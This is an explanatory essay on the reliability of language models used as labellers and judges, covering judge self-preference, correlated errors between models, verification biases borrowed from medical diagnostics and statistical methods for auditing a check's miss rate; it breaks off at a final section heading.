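Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so builders increasingly let a language model write the labels. A hallucination detector from August 2026 is a good test of this practice. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) trained it on the internal signals of mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through a few of their many sub-networks. The signals include how evenly a model uses its sub-networks and how much their outputs differ.

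For training, two models answered news questions from 2024 and 2025, once with a passage of reference evidence in the prompt and once without. Another language model, GLM-5.1, was given the question, the evidence and the answer, and labelled the answer "hallucinated" or "grounded". The best version of the detector reached an average AUROC of 0.91 on answers from a Gemma model and 0.88 on those from a smaller model, OLMoE.

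Fonseca and colleagues call the training "unsupervised" because no person marks the answers, but the judge checks them against a passage that comes from outside the answering model. This removes the most direct form of circularity, in which an error the model makes consistently is automatically labelled "right". If the model confidently gives the wrong name and the passage contains the right one, the judge can mark the answer wrong without knowing anything about the subject.

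However, the evidence doesn't make the labels correct. One question was who had been named Director of the Year at a film festival. According to the passage, the award had gone to the director of "Barbie", but her name wasn't given. Gemma correctly answered "Greta Gerwig", and the judge marked the answer as hallucinated. The judge was instructed to look for unsupported content, so the label measures whether the passage supports an answer, not whether the answer is true.

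To check the labels, one person marked 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge: grounded | Judge: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Person: grounded | 93 | 20 |
| Person: hallucinated | 7 | 80 |

The judge and the person agreed on 86.5% of the answers. The sample deliberately contained equal numbers of cases where the judge agreed and disagreed with a cruder labelling method, so the rate for the whole training set may differ. The person relied on the same passages as the judge, so the comparison may not reveal mistakes that come from those passages.

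When the judge and the person disagreed, the judge was usually too strict. It rejected 20 answers that the person accepted and accepted only 7 that the person rejected. In the multilingual study by Yeom and colleagues, an automated judge was far too lenient. Either bias is worse for training than random mistakes, because a detector can learn it as a rule.

GLM-5.1 also wrote the test labels, so the published scores measure how well the detector predicts GLM-5.1's verdicts and can't show such a bias. On the 200 answers above, a detector that matched GLM-5.1 every time would have an AUROC of 1, while one that matched the person every time would have an AUROC of only 0.865.

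Asking each question both with and without evidence creates another problem. The judge marked 85.4% of Gemma's training answers as hallucinated when the prompt contained no evidence, and 13.3% when it did. Predicting hallucinations only from whether the prompt contained evidence would give an AUROC of about 0.86 on those answers. The best detector scored 0.94 on news questions from 2026, half of them with evidence, so it probably learned more than this rule. But much of its score could come from recognising that the model had a passage to copy from, which would be little help in finding errors among answers produced under the same conditions.

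Some training questions had no evidence. One asked for the name of a new restaurant in a Delaware town, but its passage was empty. GLM-5.1 still had to judge the answer, using only the answer's wording and its own knowledge. Labels like these are reliable only if the judge doesn't share the answering model's errors.

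## Having another model do the checking

The usual remedy for a judge that shares a model's errors is to use a different judge. This loses useful information if the model has information about its own answers that no outside judge can get. Otherwise, the choice of judge depends only on how much relevant information each one has and how many of the model's errors it shares.

### Inside information about errors

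Xiao and colleagues trained two large language models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU. In the first test, the predictor saw only the question. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2% accuracy. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been about as accurate, which makes AUROC a more informative measure here.

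| Predictor | Llama, question only | Qwen, question only | Llama, answer shown | Qwen, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.838 |

Given only the question, the two models were on average about 0.01 better at predicting themselves than each other, but they were about 0.02 worse when shown the answer. Qwen is the stronger model on MMLU and can more often tell whether an answer is right, whoever wrote it.

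A test without any training gave a similar result. Five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters judged their own and one another's answers. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, and its lowest AUROC was on its own answers. Gemma3-4B scored 0.587 when judging its own answers, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.822 on those same answers.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a single predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the marked answers of eight models. It beat eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's record, by an average of 2.22 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC, with the same total amount of data. On Phi-3-mini, a model outside its training set, it also beat a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers (0.876 against 0.853). A larger record of outside labels helped, even when the labelled answers came from other models.

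Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like these can mask a model's inside information about its own correctness, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Pairs of the three models they studied, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. One model can therefore predict another's success fairly well from signs of its own success.

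Researchers trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, from the hidden state that the question produced in either the target or another model. Over all questions, using the target's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. They then tested the same probes only on questions that just one of the two models answered correctly. On factual questions in this subset, the probe using the target's hidden states predicted better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but it had no advantage in mathematics.

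The factual advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues think it comes from memory retrieval, since each model has memorized different facts. Whether a mathematics problem is hard seems to depend more on the problem than on the model solving it.

This advantage seems too small to build a check on. In a version of the test with a larger fourth model among the outsiders, the gain for the original three was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. Their own probes reached only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, which is close to guessing. The test also puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because when the two models' results differ, any sign of the outsider's own success leads to the wrong prediction about the other model. The gap is good evidence that some inside information exists, but it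 probably overstates how much a user would gain from it.

Experiments on other kinds of self-knowledge have also had mixed results. According to Ashuach and colleagues, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on their own behaviour predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models could, though mostly in simple settings. Another group found that models trained to explain their own internal computations did so better than outside models. But researchers have also found that verbal descriptions of a model's internal states can score well on benchmarks even when produced without access to those states, so a good description may reflect only general knowledge.

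*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares what 25 models say about themselves with what they do. Each model answered 300 questionnaire items about traits such as caution and wordiness 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation between self-description and human rating was 0.09, so models can evidently describe themselves consistently but inaccurately. For caution the correlation was −0.14, although human raters and a panel of language models largely agreed on which models were cautious.

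### Self-preference and deserved preference

If a model has so little inside information, there is little reason to prefer it as its own judge, and self-preference may be a reason to avoid it. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than they deserve. A strong model that usually prefers its own answers may be right to do so, and that would not count as self-preference.

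Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two cases. A judge compares its own answer with another model's, and an outside label shows which is better. Let a be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, L the average probability that it votes for itself in those pairs, and I the same average in the pairs where its answer is worse. Then

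overall bias = (1 − a) · I − a · (1 − L)

The first term is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly votes for itself, and the second is the share in which it wrongly withholds that vote. Suppose a judge has the better answer in 70% of pairs, and votes for itself in 90% of those and 40% of the rest. The terms are 0.12 and 0.07, so the overall bias is only 0.05, even though the judge wrongly favours itself in 12% of all pairs.

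But a large I doesn't prove self-preference either, because the judge got these questions wrong itself and may be unable to recognise the better answer, whoever wrote the worse one. Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model and asked again. Only the extra support the judge gives its own answer, compared with the other model's, counts as self-preference.

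In 37,448 comparisons repeating four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 32.9% and gave other models' wrong answers 4.7 points more. Some bias remained, particularly in larger models. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 65.4%, 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

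This is reassuring about favouritism, but not about whether the judge can check answers reliably. Llama 3.1 8B still gave a third of its vote to wrong answers, which is a problem for anyone relying on its verdicts, whether the cause is self-preference or lack of knowledge. The baseline also removes any support that comes from a misconception the judge shares with the other model. That is correct for measuring self-preference, but a check is supposed to catch shared misconceptions.

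### A medical panel that seems to disagree

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in every judge they tested. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. The main measure keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

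rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the author's own judge

Rank 1 is best, so a positive value means the author's own judge gave a better rank than the other judges did. The average difference was 1.22 positions, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test on 100 of the questions, the average was 1.26 when the judges had no list of criteria, so the wording of the criteria doesn't explain the difference. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62.

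How often a judge prefers its own answer would have been a misleading measure of bias here. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers best, at about 2.0 on average. Because the top rank is 1, its rank bias could hardly have exceeded 1, and it was 0.97. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answers above only 18.8% of competitors, but still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

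Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the reference is the other judges' opinion. Any one judge could be right about its own answer and the other seven wrong, but this can't be true of all eight. Only one answer in a pair can be better, so eight accurate judges would rank their own answers above competitors' 50% of the time on average, whereas these judges did so 65% of the time.

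The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because they make different comparisons. Roytburg and colleagues compare how one judge rates answers by different models, whereas Ansari and colleagues compare how different judges rate the same answer. Suppose a model believes that a certain drug is the best first treatment. Its own answer recommends the drug, and as a judge it favours every answer that does. The second study's method counts this as self-preference, because judges with other beliefs rank the answer lower. The first study's method would show no self-preference if the other model's answer recommended the same drug. The studies also use different tasks. Roytburg and colleagues found that more of the bias remained on translation, instruction-following and truthfulness than on mathematics, and medical advice also leaves much room for differences of opinion.

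Choosing a more capable judge may not reduce its bias towards its own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), models chose between their own answers and others of equal quality, and greater capability was often unrelated to self-preference or associated with more of it. Asking judges to compare the answers on one criterion at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. However, two language models had decided which answers were equal in quality. Human experts agreed with those decisions in about 80% of cases chosen to be difficult.

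### Names, labels and relatives

Ansari and colleagues tested how much it helps to hide authors' names from the judges. On 200 of the medical questions, they had the judges rank the same answers again with the names shown. The average rank bias fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. The judges were therefore responding mostly to the answers themselves, which fits the earlier finding that verifiers of medical-image answers favoured their own mistakes in a fresh, anonymous context.

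Labels can matter a good deal in other settings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so that no model could reveal itself by its wording. The same models then scored the selections. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. For both of those judges, at least 81% of the ratings on every criterion fell on two adjacent scores.

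The researchers then labelled selections as either "your own" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled "your own". The difference was 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the criterion, and the true author made no detectable difference. In the medical study, the labels were product names, which a model may not connect with itself, and the judges saw all the answers side by side. Hiding authorship is worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but it can't be the main protection.

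Using a different model from the same company isn't much protection either. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families choose between answers from those families. They never gave a judge its own answers. They ran each comparison in both orders, and an answer had to win both times to count as the winner. If the verdict changed with the order, each answer got half a point.

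Comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families mismeasures family preference when one family writes better answers.

| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the family's own judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| That judge's average support for other families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| Average support for the family from other judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| Apparent bias, comparing families | 0.160 | −0.004 |
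| Bias, comparing judges of the same family's answers | 0.076 | 0.076 |

When the comparison held the answers fixed, Qwen's and Yi's judges had the same bias. Without that control, Qwen's judge looked biased and Yi's looked impartial, but only because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. The bias averaged 6.7 percentage points over all four families, and adding human opinions of the answers to the analysis didn't reduce it.

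Judges seem to prefer text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. Such text was about twice as predictable to a judge per token as text from other families. Allowing for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference. Familiarity would also fit Chae and colleagues' finding that blind self-preference disappeared with ready-made sentences, which no model had written.

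In the same panel, swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict in 55.4% of comparisons, a larger fault than family preference. A builder who replaces a judge to avoid family preference but shows each pair in only one order may leave the larger fault uncorrected.

### What two models get wrong together

A judge without any favouritism can still miss errors because it makes them too. Suppose two models each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would match in being right or wrong on 82%. Suppose they actually match on 94%. Error consistency is the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

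k = (observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match) = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67

Only one of the two models is right on the remaining 6% of questions. Since they are equally accurate, each is the only one wrong on 3%. Each is wrong on 10% in total, so both are wrong on 7%.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Error consistency of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 870 |
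| Only the first model wrong | 90 | 30 |
| Only the second model wrong | 90 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 70 |

If the second model checks the first, it answers correctly on only 30 of the 100 questions the first model got wrong, compared with 90 if their errors were independent. Measuring each model's accuracy would not reveal this difference.

Some of the other 70 errors, where the checker is also wrong, can still be caught if the checker answers the question for itself and the program compares the two answers. On a question with one right answer, two different answers can't both be right, so a disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, though it doesn't show which. Suppose the two models give the same wrong answer in 42 of the 70 cases. The comparison flags the other 28, along with the 30 errors that the checker gets right, so the miss rate is 42%. It also raises 30 false alarms,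 where only the checker is wrong.

This advantage depends on the task. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so when both models are wrong, they agree and the error goes unnoticed. On an open question with several acceptable answers, the models may disagree even when both are right. A checker that reads the first model's answer before forming its own may also accept a mistake it would not have made alone.

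### Measuring similar mistakes

Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match, so it can't tell these cases apart. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that does. It keeps the same form,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

but agreement now means choosing the same option. For each question, the observed agreement is Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o) over the options o, where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for that option. This is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. A model that gives two options 49% and 51% therefore counts as similar to one that gives them 51% and 49%, although their top choices differ.

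The chance agreement is the agreement expected if the models were independent and their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. If the 1,000 questions in the example have four options each and both models are certain of their choices, the chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813. With identical wrong answers on 42 of the 70 questions both models get wrong, the observed agreement is 0.912 and κ is 0.53. If all 70 wrong answers were identical, κ would be 0.68, and if none were, it would be 0.30. Error consistency is 0.67 in all three cases.

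Goel and colleagues used the measure to study judges. They had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers, and measured the models' accuracy and similarity on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. After adjusting for accuracy, all nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

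A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels also improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The correlation between the models' similarity and the improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how shared errors distort a judge's marks when its own answers serve as the key. The judge accepts wrong answers that match its own mistakes and rejects right answers to questions it got wrong. As a result, less accurate models scored too high, especially those from the judge's own company, and more accurate models scored too low. A weak judge can't recognise a better model, which may partly explain why Jain's weaker outside checker did worse than self-selection.

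### Are errors converging?

As models become more accurate, their remaining mistakes may overlap more. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the more accurate models were more similar to each other, as measured by CAPA. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

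Kim and colleagues found the same relationship with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often, even after accounting for whether the two models came from the same company and, on the second leaderboard, whether they shared an architecture.

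Some of this agreement may not be harmful. If the answer key is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error, and such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so even unrelated models agree more often than they would by choosing at random.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for wrong options that tempt many models. They tested 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they took the questions that at least one got wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. They set the chance level by how often the other 36 models' wrong answers matched on the same question.

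The excess over chance was modest. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, the average ranged from 0.17 for pairs of models that write most alike to 0.09 for pairs that write least alike. The pair in the worked example would score about 0.30 if other models' wrong answers matched half the time, so it is worse than a typical case. Even a small excess matters, though, when people treat the check as independent.

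A measure of how differently two models write may help in choosing a checker, because it needs no labels. A compression program shrinks the two models' answers to open-ended prompts, separately and together. The more the combined text shrinks, after adjusting for how often each character occurs, the more patterns the models share. On all ten benchmarks, pairs with fewer shared patterns made fewer of the same mistakes, even after controlling for the models' ability and how similar their answers were in meaning. The average correlation between writing difference and shared mistakes was only −0.22, so the measure can help shortlist checkers but isn't enough to approve one.

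The figures from forecasting are much more alarming. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The human figure also comes from earlier research, so it may not be directly comparable.

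I find the evidence for shared errors convincing and the evidence for convergence weaker, because the latter comes mostly from comparisons of stronger and weaker models, not of successive generations on the same questions. Tieman and Markou's results don't settle the matter, since they cover one population of models and use a stricter baseline than the earlier studies.

### When the same model may judge

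Many builders will use the same model anyway, because it is already installed and a stronger verifier costs more. AI Evals FAQ's *Can I use the same model* (2025) says this is usually fine, because judging is a different task from answering and what matters is how well the judge agrees with human labels on examples not used to develop it. It recommends aiming for a high true positive rate and a high true negative rate. If a positive is a right answer, the true positive rate is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects, or 1 minus the miss rate.

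The difference between answering and judging is a weak reason to trust a model to check its own answers, since the same misconception can affect both tasks. Requiring human labels is sound, because they measure the judge against something outside the model. A same-model judge that passes a good test is better than an untested judge from another company, though how far to trust it depends on which errors the test contains.

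In the earlier example of a thousand answers, the miss rate doubled after the model improved, only because stable errors made up a larger share of the remaining errors. The test therefore needs enough stable errors to report their miss rate separately, and the builder has to repeat it when the model changes. Planted errors are a poor substitute because models often catch them more easily than their own.

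The wrong answers should also come from the model that the judge will check in practice. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every pairing of model and judge against true answers, because how leniently a judge scores depends on which model wrote the answers. The questions should cover the subjects and languages that users will bring, including subjects where the model's knowledge is out of date.

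The people who label the answers must be able to recognise the errors, which for medical advice means clinicians with access to current guidance. They should label the answers before seeing the judge's verdict. A panel of language models can't replace them, even if its members agree. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with a language-model panel's ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. The evidence for this difference is a single test that barely reached significance, but agreement within the panel could not have revealed the difference.

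## Measuring what the check misses

If labellers have seen a check's verdict, it may sway the labels that are then used to score the check. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. Partial verification bias arises when a study follows up only some of its test results. Both biases can make a check's miss rate look much lower than it is.

### When the test helps make the diagnosis

Incorporation bias occurs when the test being evaluated is part of the reference it is compared with. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study of scans used to detect faults in shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The study counted a shunt as faulty if neurosurgeons decided to operate, but the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. A misleading scan could therefore lead the surgeons to the same wrong diagnosis, and the study would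 count the scan as correct. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a more extreme case, in which three studies of police drug evaluations used the same sobriety test as both the test and the reference for impairment.

In an invented example, 100 of 200 patients have a disease. A scan misses 30 of the sick patients and gives a false alarm for 20 of the healthy ones. Doctors who have seen the scan make the final diagnosis, and they follow it in half the cases where it is wrong.

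| | Scan positive | Scan negative |
|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 70 | 30 |
| Is healthy | 20 | 80 |
| Doctors record the disease | 80 | 15 |
| Doctors record no disease | 10 | 95 |

The scan misses 30% of the sick patients, but according to the doctors' records, it misses only 15 of 95, or 16%. Its false alarm rate also appears to be 10% instead of 20%.

When we test a check on a model, a wrong answer is like the disease and a rejection is like a positive scan. Suppose a reviewer of the thousand answers described at the start sees "accepted" beside each of the 100 stable errors and therefore labels 60 of them correct. The labels then show 240 errors, of which the check accepted 40, so its miss rate appears to be 17% instead of the true 33%.

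*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested code-quality judgements on 54 software directories, but human experts had scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The agents and judges in the study all came from one model family, and the paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with a model's labels. Calibration against 15 human scores should remove some of the model's errors, but it can't correct a fault that those 15 cases didn't reveal.

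A reference that is separate from the test can cause a similar problem. Pavlou and colleagues explain that errors in the reference make a test look better if the reference and the test tend to be wrong about the same patients, and worse if their errors are independent. Labels from another model can therefore make a check look better than it is when the two models share errors.

### When only some results get followed up

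Partial verification bias is common in screening, because doctors rarely order an invasive procedure for someone whose screening test was normal. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients, in which most of those with an abnormal scan have a biopsy but few of the others do.

| Scan | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Cancers expected in the whole group |
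|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But each biopsy in the second row stands for ten patients. Scaling both rows to full size gives 67 of 117, or 57%. This correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed, assumes that doctors chose patients for biopsy based on the scan alone.

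The effect can be just as large in practice. In a heart-scan study that Pavlou and colleagues cite, the correction lowered the estimated share of diseased patients that the scan detected from 98% to 65%, and raised the estimated share of healthy patients that it cleared from 13% to 67%. One review in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

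A company has the same problem if it investigates most of the answers its check rejects but few of those it accepts. If the table described 500 answers, of which the check rejected 100, the miss rate calculated from the investigated cases would be 9%, while the corrected rate would be 43%. Using user complaints to choose which accepted answers to investigate is even worse, because users may share a popular misconception and never complain about answers that repeat it. Scaling up the complaints can't recover those errors.

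### A verifier's errors, measured from outside

Some systems learn only from the answers they reject. Rajput and colleagues studied cascades, in which a cheap model answers every question, a verifier judges the answers, and a stronger model replaces those the verifier rejects. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to answer school word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH). The verifier received the problem and the written solution but not the known answer. The researchers used the known answers only for measurement, so they could count the errors the verifier accepted.

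| Problems | Answering model | Verifier | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 0.5 billion parameters | gpt-4o-mini | 0.12 | 0.08–0.17 |
| School | 14 billion parameters | gpt-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.44–0.66 |
| Competition | 7 billion parameters | gpt-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.32–0.53 |
| Competition | 7 billion parameters | gpt-5-mini | 0.09 | 0.04–0.17 |
| Competition | 7 billion parameters | gpt-4.1 | 0.05 | 0.02–0.12 |

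With the verifier fixed, the miss rate rose with the size of the answering model and then levelled off, with differences between the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter models falling within the margin of error. Rajput and colleagues think the rate rose because stronger models make subtler mistakes. The rise may also come partly from stronger models making fewer obvious mistakes, as in the thousand-answer example. Faults in the answer key could add to it too, just as they can inflate estimates of shared errors.

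A stronger verifier missed far fewer errors, but it also rejected more answers than were wrong. On the competition problems, 39% of the answers were wrong and gpt-4.1 rejected 46%. Out of 200 answers, that is about 78 errors and 92 rejections. About 74 of the rejected answers were wrong and 18 were right. Rajput and colleagues conclude that achieving a low miss rate loses the savings a cascade should provide. That is fair for these problems, but even a perfect verifier would have sent 39% of them to the stronger model, so most of the cost of using that model comes from the cheap model's errors.

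They then tried to improve the 7-billion-parameter model with the rejected school problems. In each round, a teacher model supplied a solution to every problem whose answer the verifier had rejected, and the researchers retrained the 7-billion-parameter model on all the solutions collected so far. They also had the verifier estimate the error rate of the cascade's final answers. This estimate stayed near 3% in every round, while the true error rate moved between 14% and 32%. Without retraining, the true error rate stayed near 13%. The retraining had damaged the model, but the verifier's estimate did not show this. The verifier had already accepted most of the answers it was assessing, so a low estimate was almost guaranteed.

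### The proposed error floor

Rajput and colleagues also offer a theory of what would happen if such retraining worked. Let q be the share of the model's answers that are wrong and β the miss rate. The errors then fall into two groups:

- detected errors, d = q · (1 − β)
- accepted errors, b = q · β

Each round of training removes a fraction c of the detected errors. The model gets no corrections for the accepted errors, but it may become better at the task in general. Let γ be the reduction in accepted errors for each unit of detected errors removed. Then

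d_next = (1 − c) · d

b_next = b − γ · (d − d_next)

After many rounds, d approaches zero. The reductions in d add up to its starting value d₀, so the accepted errors approach

b_final = b₀ − γ · d₀ = q₀β₀ − γ · q₀(1 − β₀)

This is the proposed floor. If training has no side benefit (γ = 0), it equals q₀β₀, the share of all answers that were wrong and accepted at the start. In the thousand-answer example, that is 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.10, or 10%. With γ = 0.2, the floor would be 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.06, or 6%. If the system also trained on accepted answers as if they were right, each round would reinforce some of the accepted errors and raise the final figure, much as majority-vote rewards can.

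The derivation assumes that the questions stay the same, that the verifier always misses the same kinds of error, and that the replacement answers eventually contain no errors. In a simulation with simple classifiers, q₀β₀ was 33% and the delivered error settled at 25%. It settled at 30% when accepted answers were also used for training, and reached zero with a perfect verifier. The verifier's estimate of the delivered error was below 5% with either kind of training. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that some error was almost bound to remain, because the simulation kept the accepted errors out of the training data.

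No experiment has confirmed the floor in a language model. The researchers tried to retrain models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using teacher models from the same family and from a different one, and every attempt made the model worse. Training on the hardest problems eventually broke the format of the model's answers. Each retraining result comes from a single run, and all the problems were mathematical. A single run can show that a verifier's estimate can stay flat while the true error more than doubles, but not how often this happens.

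In the same simulation, training on outside labels for a random 40% of items lowered the delivered error only from 25% to 22%, because most of those labels went to items the verifier already judged well. Random labels are still good for measuring a system, despite being an inefficient way to repair it.

### An audit in five steps

A builder can measure a check's errors without being able to correct them:

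1. List every point where the model enters the check.
2. Label a random sample of accepted answers from outside.
3. Estimate the error rate, with an interval.
4. Test the check on new subjects and on planted errors.
5. Repeat the audit after each update.

The list in the first step should cover the check's input, its verdict and its training labels, and also whether a model wrote the reference answers, chose the threshold or filtered out "ambiguous" questions.

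The second step depends on random selection. Suppose reviewers label 200 of the 800 accepted answers in the thousand-answer example and find 25 errors. If they chose the answers for convenience, they can conclude only that between 25 and 625 of the 800 are wrong, because any number of the other 600 could be wrong. With random selection, the sample's error rate is very unlikely to differ much from that of the other 600.

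Reviewers may still look harder where they expect errors, as long as they correct for it. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, divide answers into groups by the model's stated confidence, label a random sample from each group, and weight the results by the size of the groups. Suppose 600 accepted answers have high confidence and 200 have low confidence. Reviewers label 100 from each group and find 6 and 32 errors. The plain average is 19%, but the weighted estimate is

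0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 32% = 12.5%

The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, because it is only used to sort answers into groups. The gain in precision may be small, though. In Choi and colleagues' simulations with GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test, 200 labels spread in proportion to group size gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, while simple random sampling would give about 2.8. Taking equal numbers from every group gave an error of 4.6 points, because it took too many labels from small groups.

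### How precise is the estimate?

With a simple random sample, 25 errors among 200 accepted answers give an estimated risk of 12.5%. The usual 95% interval is

0.125 ± 1.96 × √(0.125 × 0.875 / 200) = 0.125 ± 0.046

or about 8% to 17%. This treats the 800 answers as a sample of what the system will produce in future. For those 800 alone, the margin shrinks to about 4.0 points, because reviewers have already seen a quarter of them. Halving the margin for future answers would take about 800 labels, four times as many.

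The formula breaks down when reviewers find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives a better limit for medical side effects. If the true error rate is π, the chance of finding no errors in n independent answers is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 accepted answers contain no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 0.99%. For n answers without an error, the limit is approximately 3/n, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three. The error rate could therefore still be about 1%, or 10,000 wrong answers in a million.

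These labels are not enough to estimate the miss rate, which depends on how many errors the check rejected as well as how many it accepted. If the sample suggests that 100 of the 800 accepted answers are wrong, the miss rate could be anywhere from 33% (100/300), if all 200 rejected answers are also wrong, to 100%, if they are all right.

Suppose reviewers also label 50 of the 200 rejected answers and find that all 50 are wrong. By the same formula, at least 94% of the rejected answers are probably wrong, or roughly 188 to 200 errors. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the accepted answers, where the interval is about 63 to 137 errors. If all 200 rejected answers are wrong, the miss rate is between 24% and 41%.

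When the check accepts very few errors, a handful of cases can change the result. In the biopsy example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 patients with normal scans would raise the estimated detection rate from 57% to 77%. The estimate would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. The AUROC can be just as unstable. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people with a true AUROC of 0.75, in which about 10% had the reference test, mostly people with high screening scores. Estimates from five repetitions ranged from 0.55 to 0.85 after correction for verification bias.

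### New subjects, planted errors and updates

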